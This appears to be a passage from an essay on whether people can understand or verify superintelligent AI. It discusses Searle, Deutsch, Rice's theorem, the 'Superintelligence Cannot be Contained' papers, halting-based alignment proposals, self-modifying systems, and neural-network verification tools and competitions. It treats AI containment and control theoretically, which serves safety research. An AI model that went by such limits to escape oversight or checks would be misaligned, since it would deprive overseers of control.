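This is a good reason to treat efficiency as part of what we mean by intelligence. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes that a lookup table merely uses memory to avoid almost all the work, and argues that such a program is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. If we judged minds only by what they could compute with unlimited resources, the table, the brain and a person with a pencil would all be equal. Deutsch's argument establishes this kind of equality, which is too weak to distinguish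 a superintelligence from a lookup table.

### Following rules and understanding them

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rules and the paper. On either view, the person alone doesn't understand Chinese. Similarly, someone who worked through Mistral Large 4 by hand might write a good answer in a language they couldn't read.

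A commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* makes a similar point about learning. He says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without any idea why he was doing it, and that if he had forgotten a rule he couldn't have worked it out again. Deutsch can accept all of this, because he never says that following rules amounts to understanding. But then he can't use the universality of computation to show that people could understand whatever they can compute.

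Extending the brain itself might help more than a notebook. The same commenter accepts that if new hardware gradually merged with his mind, a future version of him could come to understand anything, though that version might be unable to explain it to his present self. Patel doubts that anyone can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. With existing tools, information passes slowly from computer to brain, since most people read only about four or five words a second however fast their computer is.

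Working memory may also set a limit, since most people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no human can understand some ideas because human memory and attention are limited. He adds that a human mind has finitely many possible states, so nobody can fully understand a mind that has many more.

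The argument from states is weak because understanding something doesn't require a copy of it. Engineers understand laptops, though the number of a laptop's possible memory states has billions of digits. Limited working memory is a more serious problem. Paper can store a hundred facts, but someone still has to notice how they fit together. People partly get round this by grouping things. A chess master sees a castled king as one item, where a beginner sees several pieces. Hall's example is four-dimensional objects, which nobody can visualise but people learn to reason about with practice. This works when an idea divides into parts that a person can master one at a time, but nobody has shown that every idea does.

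### What would settle the question

To prove his claim about explaining, Deutsch would need to define explaining as exactly as Turing defined computing. Turing could list what a person does when calculating by rote, but nobody has such a list for inventing a theory. Deutsch would also have to show that people can extend their own minds about as fast as AI improves, since equal potential is little help to people while they are a thousand times slower.

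To refute Deutsch, his opponents would need an idea that some mind can grasp but no person can, even with notes, good teaching and unlimited time. People couldn't recognise such an idea by thinking of it, but indirect evidence might be possible. Suppose one AI taught an idea to another, which then used it to solve new problems, while the best human students learned nothing useful from the same teacher over many years. That would count against Deutsch, though he could always answer that the students needed a better explanation or more time.

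The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis may become a test of this kind. The version written for human readers was unreadable and would have taken almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day, but the shortened Lean proof would fill only about 1,900 pages at 40 lines a page. If mathematicians come to understand the argument in the next few years, the only obstacles were its length and presentation, as Deutsch would expect. If AI systems can extend it to new theorems but mathematicians still can't follow it decades from now, Rees's suggestion will look more plausible.

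## Deciding in advance whether a program will do harm

People who can't follow a superintelligence's reasoning might still hope to find out, before running it, whether it will do harm. Computability theory shows that no program can correctly determine this for every program. But people assess one program at a time, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding the answer for a particular program.

### Rice's theorem

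Suppose a bank wants to be sure that its login software accepts only one password. The software accepts "swordfish" at once. For any other entry, it runs an unrelated program p and accepts the entry if p stops. If p ever stops, the software accepts every entry, so the bank can't be sure it accepts only one password without knowing that p never stops. A test that worked on all login software would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

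In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that the same difficulty affects almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no program can always decide correctly whether a given program has it. The proof doesn't cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether it has more than 1,000 lines, which anyone can answer by counting them.

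### Computing first and doing harm afterwards

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this kind of argument to harm. Their proof has four steps.

1. Suppose that a program called Harm takes any program and any input, always stops, and correctly determines whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. For any program T and input I, write a program HaltHarm that runs T on I in isolation, so that this part can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
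3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops on I, and otherwise never gets that far.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm would therefore show whether T stops on I. Since no program can do this for every T and I, Harm can't exist.

For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete every file on the computer if it finds one. A perfect checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that no such number exists.

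The theorem assumes that the checker must handle every possible program, that those programs may run for any length of time, and that the checker must always answer and never be wrong. If any of these conditions is relaxed, the proof no longer applies.

### From the theorem to the headline

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no program can do this in general. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), is more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract calls "such containment" impossible, while the journal's abstract calls "total containment" impossible. The journal version also notes that the halting theorem doesn't make every program unpredictable.

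Applying the proof to a superintelligence requires assuming that it can simulate a universal machine, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms people. Universality alone would not be enough. For example, a universal program might simulate any Turing machine you describe to it and show the result on the screen, but have no instruction for deleting files. Anyone who reads its code can see that it will never delete a file, whatever the input. The proof applies only to a program that can carry out an arbitrary computation and then do harm, and nobody has shown that every superintelligence must be such a program.

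*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, claiming to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. But undecidability describes a class of questions as a whole, and many properties of a single universal program can still be easy to prove.

A checker may also answer "unknown". For the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, it can report, without settling the conjecture, that it found an instruction to delete files and couldn't prove that the program never reaches it. The developer can then remove the instruction or decide not to run the program. Such a checker can be right whenever it answers "safe", but it will reject some harmless programs. A checker that always answers "unknown" is never wrong either, so a checker's value depends on how many useful programs it can approve.

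Alfonseca and colleagues write in the journal version that the best one can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but this is true only of checkers that must answer yes or no. They also note that people run billions of programs without proof that none of them will start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that none will. They say it isn't obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. A new kind of system would lack ordinary software's long record of not starting wars.

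In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem may not cover the traits people care about. A self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren aboard might have less than a second to choose a path. A program that takes a minute to find the best path is dangerous, even though it gives the same output as a fast one. If being safe or moral depends on speed as well as on inputs and outputs, Rice's theorem alone can't show that it is undecidable.

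This objection is correct but doesn't make a perfect checker possible. Fox accepts that harm, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, is undecidable, and questions outside Rice's theorem can be undecidable too. For example, Rice's theorem doesn't cover the question of whether a program both stops and has an even number of lines, because the answer depends partly on how the program is written. But adding a blank line if needed makes the number of lines even without changing what the program does, so a method for answering this question would solve the halting problem.

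### Programs written together with proofs

Developers choose which programs to build, so they don't have to assess arbitrary ones. They can write a program together with a proof of its properties, and change the program whenever they can't complete the proof. The theorem about harm doesn't prevent this, because the proof only has to work for one program.

CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues began developing in the 2000s, translates programs written in C into machine code. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves what the program does. In 2011 a group that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs reported errors in every one. In CompCert, it found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover.

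An operating system's kernel is the part that controls memory and decides what other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof that the C code of a small kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for about 8,700 lines of C. The project took around 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools. At the same rate, an operating system of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years.

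AI could greatly reduce the work of writing such proofs. The systems that wrote millions of lines of Lean for the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also write much of the proof for a kernel, and a small, trusted program can check the proof whether a person or an AI wrote it. But people still have to decide what to prove. The 2009 proof also assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly.

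Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification unusable for superintelligence because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs. The universal simulator example shows that this conclusion is too strong for simple properties. Their argument is more convincing for complex properties of systems that act in the world, and nobody has yet verified a system of that kind. Developers also train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so a proof has no step-by-step design to follow.

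### Requiring programs to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can check an arbitrary AI. They propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat might output 1.3. Adding a final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0 guarantees a valid probability, however the network was trained.

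They also want every system to be certain to stop. A single run of an ordinary neural network always stops because it consists of a fixed number of operations. But an agent that runs a language model repeatedly until the model's output indicates that the task is finished may never stop. A counter that ends the process after a set number of rounds would guarantee that it stops. A "judge" program could then approve or reject every output, and the system could replace each rejected one with a harmless default.

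Another suggestion is to give the system a score of R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. Stopping then becomes the best choice for a system that maximises the score. This is weaker than a counter because it assumes that a trained system pursues the objective it was given, which is part of what Melo and colleagues want to guarantee.

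They write that ensuring that a system stops also makes its other properties decidable. That is true if its inputs have a fixed size, as in their main example, but not in general. Suppose the bank's login software now handles a wrong entry of n characters by running p for only n steps. It accepts the entry if p has stopped by then and rejects it otherwise. This version always stops quickly. But it still accepts only one password exactly when p never stops, so no general test can decide whether it accepts only one. If the bank limits entries to 20 characters, the software never runs p for more than 20 steps, and a tester can find out by running p for 20 steps. The proposal therefore needs a limit on input size as well as on time.

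Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that stops may still do harm, and that the hardest part in practice is defining the judge. They also warn that a decidable question can take far too long to answer, and suggest aiming for checks of about 2^80 cases instead of 2^1,000,000. A machine that checked 10^18 cases a second would check 2^80 in two weeks. But 80 bits is just ten characters of text, so checking every case is possible only for very small systems.

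Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in a single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that checking one finite system at a time isn't enough for an AI that modifies itself. No program can decide in general whether a property will survive the next modification, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program has the property now. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing in any meaningful way can have a lasting guarantee.

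The theorem is sound for arbitrary modifications, but the conclusion is too strong. A system could accept only new versions of itself that come with a proof of the required property. It would then keep that property through any number of changes, as long as the proofs address the right property and the part that checks them never changes. Such a system might have to reject some useful improvements because it can't find a proof, but that doesn't mean it must stop improving.

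### Limited time and too many inputs

Simulating a program's first t steps on one input shows what it does in those steps. The same question is decidable for all inputs together, because a program can read at most t symbols in t steps, which leaves only finitely many cases to check.

Checking every input can still be infeasible because there are too many. Researchers often test verification methods on ACAS Xu, a family of small neural networks designed to help drones avoid other aircraft. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and takes five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. If each number has 32 bits, there are 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible inputs. At 10^18 inputs a second, checking them all would take about 5 × 10^22 years. Even a small greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has about 10^1,888 possible versions.

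### Verifying neural networks

A better method uses the network's structure. Many networks consist of sums and an operation called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If you know which ReLUs receive positive numbers, the network reduces to a linear formula, and a fast method can check all the inputs in that case at once. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, such cases.

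In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. The proof turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

The network gives a clause of three variables the value 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and a few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network then adds up the values of the clauses, and the total can reach the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. A fast method for deciding whether a network's output can reach a given value, if it worked for every ReLU network, would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

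As with protein folding, this is a worst-case result, and practical methods avoid most of the cases. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 4. The first term lies between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 3, so the output must lie between −3 and 4. This rough calculation covers infinitely many inputs at once and proves that the output never exceeds 5. To prove that it never exceeds 1, a verifier can split the range into two cases. For x up to 1, the second term is 0, so the output is x, which is at most 1. For x above 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1.

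α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such tools in both 2025 and 2026, combines refined versions of these two steps. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or for running out of time, but loses 150 for a wrong one. One mistake therefore cancels fifteen correct answers.

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tools didn't necessarily verify every property of each network, and the properties were narrow. For the largest network, which classifies photographs, a typical question was whether slight changes to some pixels of one particular photograph could change the answer. The competition also included two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language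 models. They had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each, and classified about 60 per cent of images correctly.

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the biggest of these networks. A useful guarantee for a language model would also have to cover all the texts people might give it, not just small changes to one of them. Some tools can handle larger networks by giving only a probability that the property holds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem".

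Rounding is a further difficulty because many verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, while real chips round them, and different chips or software may round differently. A network that satisfies a property in exact arithmetic can narrowly violate it when it runs. For 2026 the organisers therefore required any input offered as a counterexample to meet the stated conditions exactly. If the network's output missed the violation threshold by up to 0.0001, they put the case in a separate category that could not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

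### What counts as harm?

All these methods need a precise statement of the property to check. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has defined harm, and Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written the judge. Engineers can specify that an aircraft network must not advise a turn towards a nearby plane, but "Do not harm people" is much harder to specify. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm. Leben also points out that any action could lead to harm, so a machine could do nothing at all without a threshold for how likely the harm must be.

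People disagree about what counts as harm, and a proof can't settle which definition is right. If the definition leaves something out, a system can satisfy it and still do damage. A judge that looks only for threats, for example, would approve a polite message that states the wrong dose of a medicine.

Harm also depends on facts outside the program. A program that prints "the bridge is safe" is helpful if the bridge is sound and dangerous if it isn't. A checker would need an accurate description of the world as well as the code, and sometimes that description would have to include the future. A program that decides today how much water to keep behind a dam may prevent a shortage or contribute to a flood, depending on how much rain falls next month.
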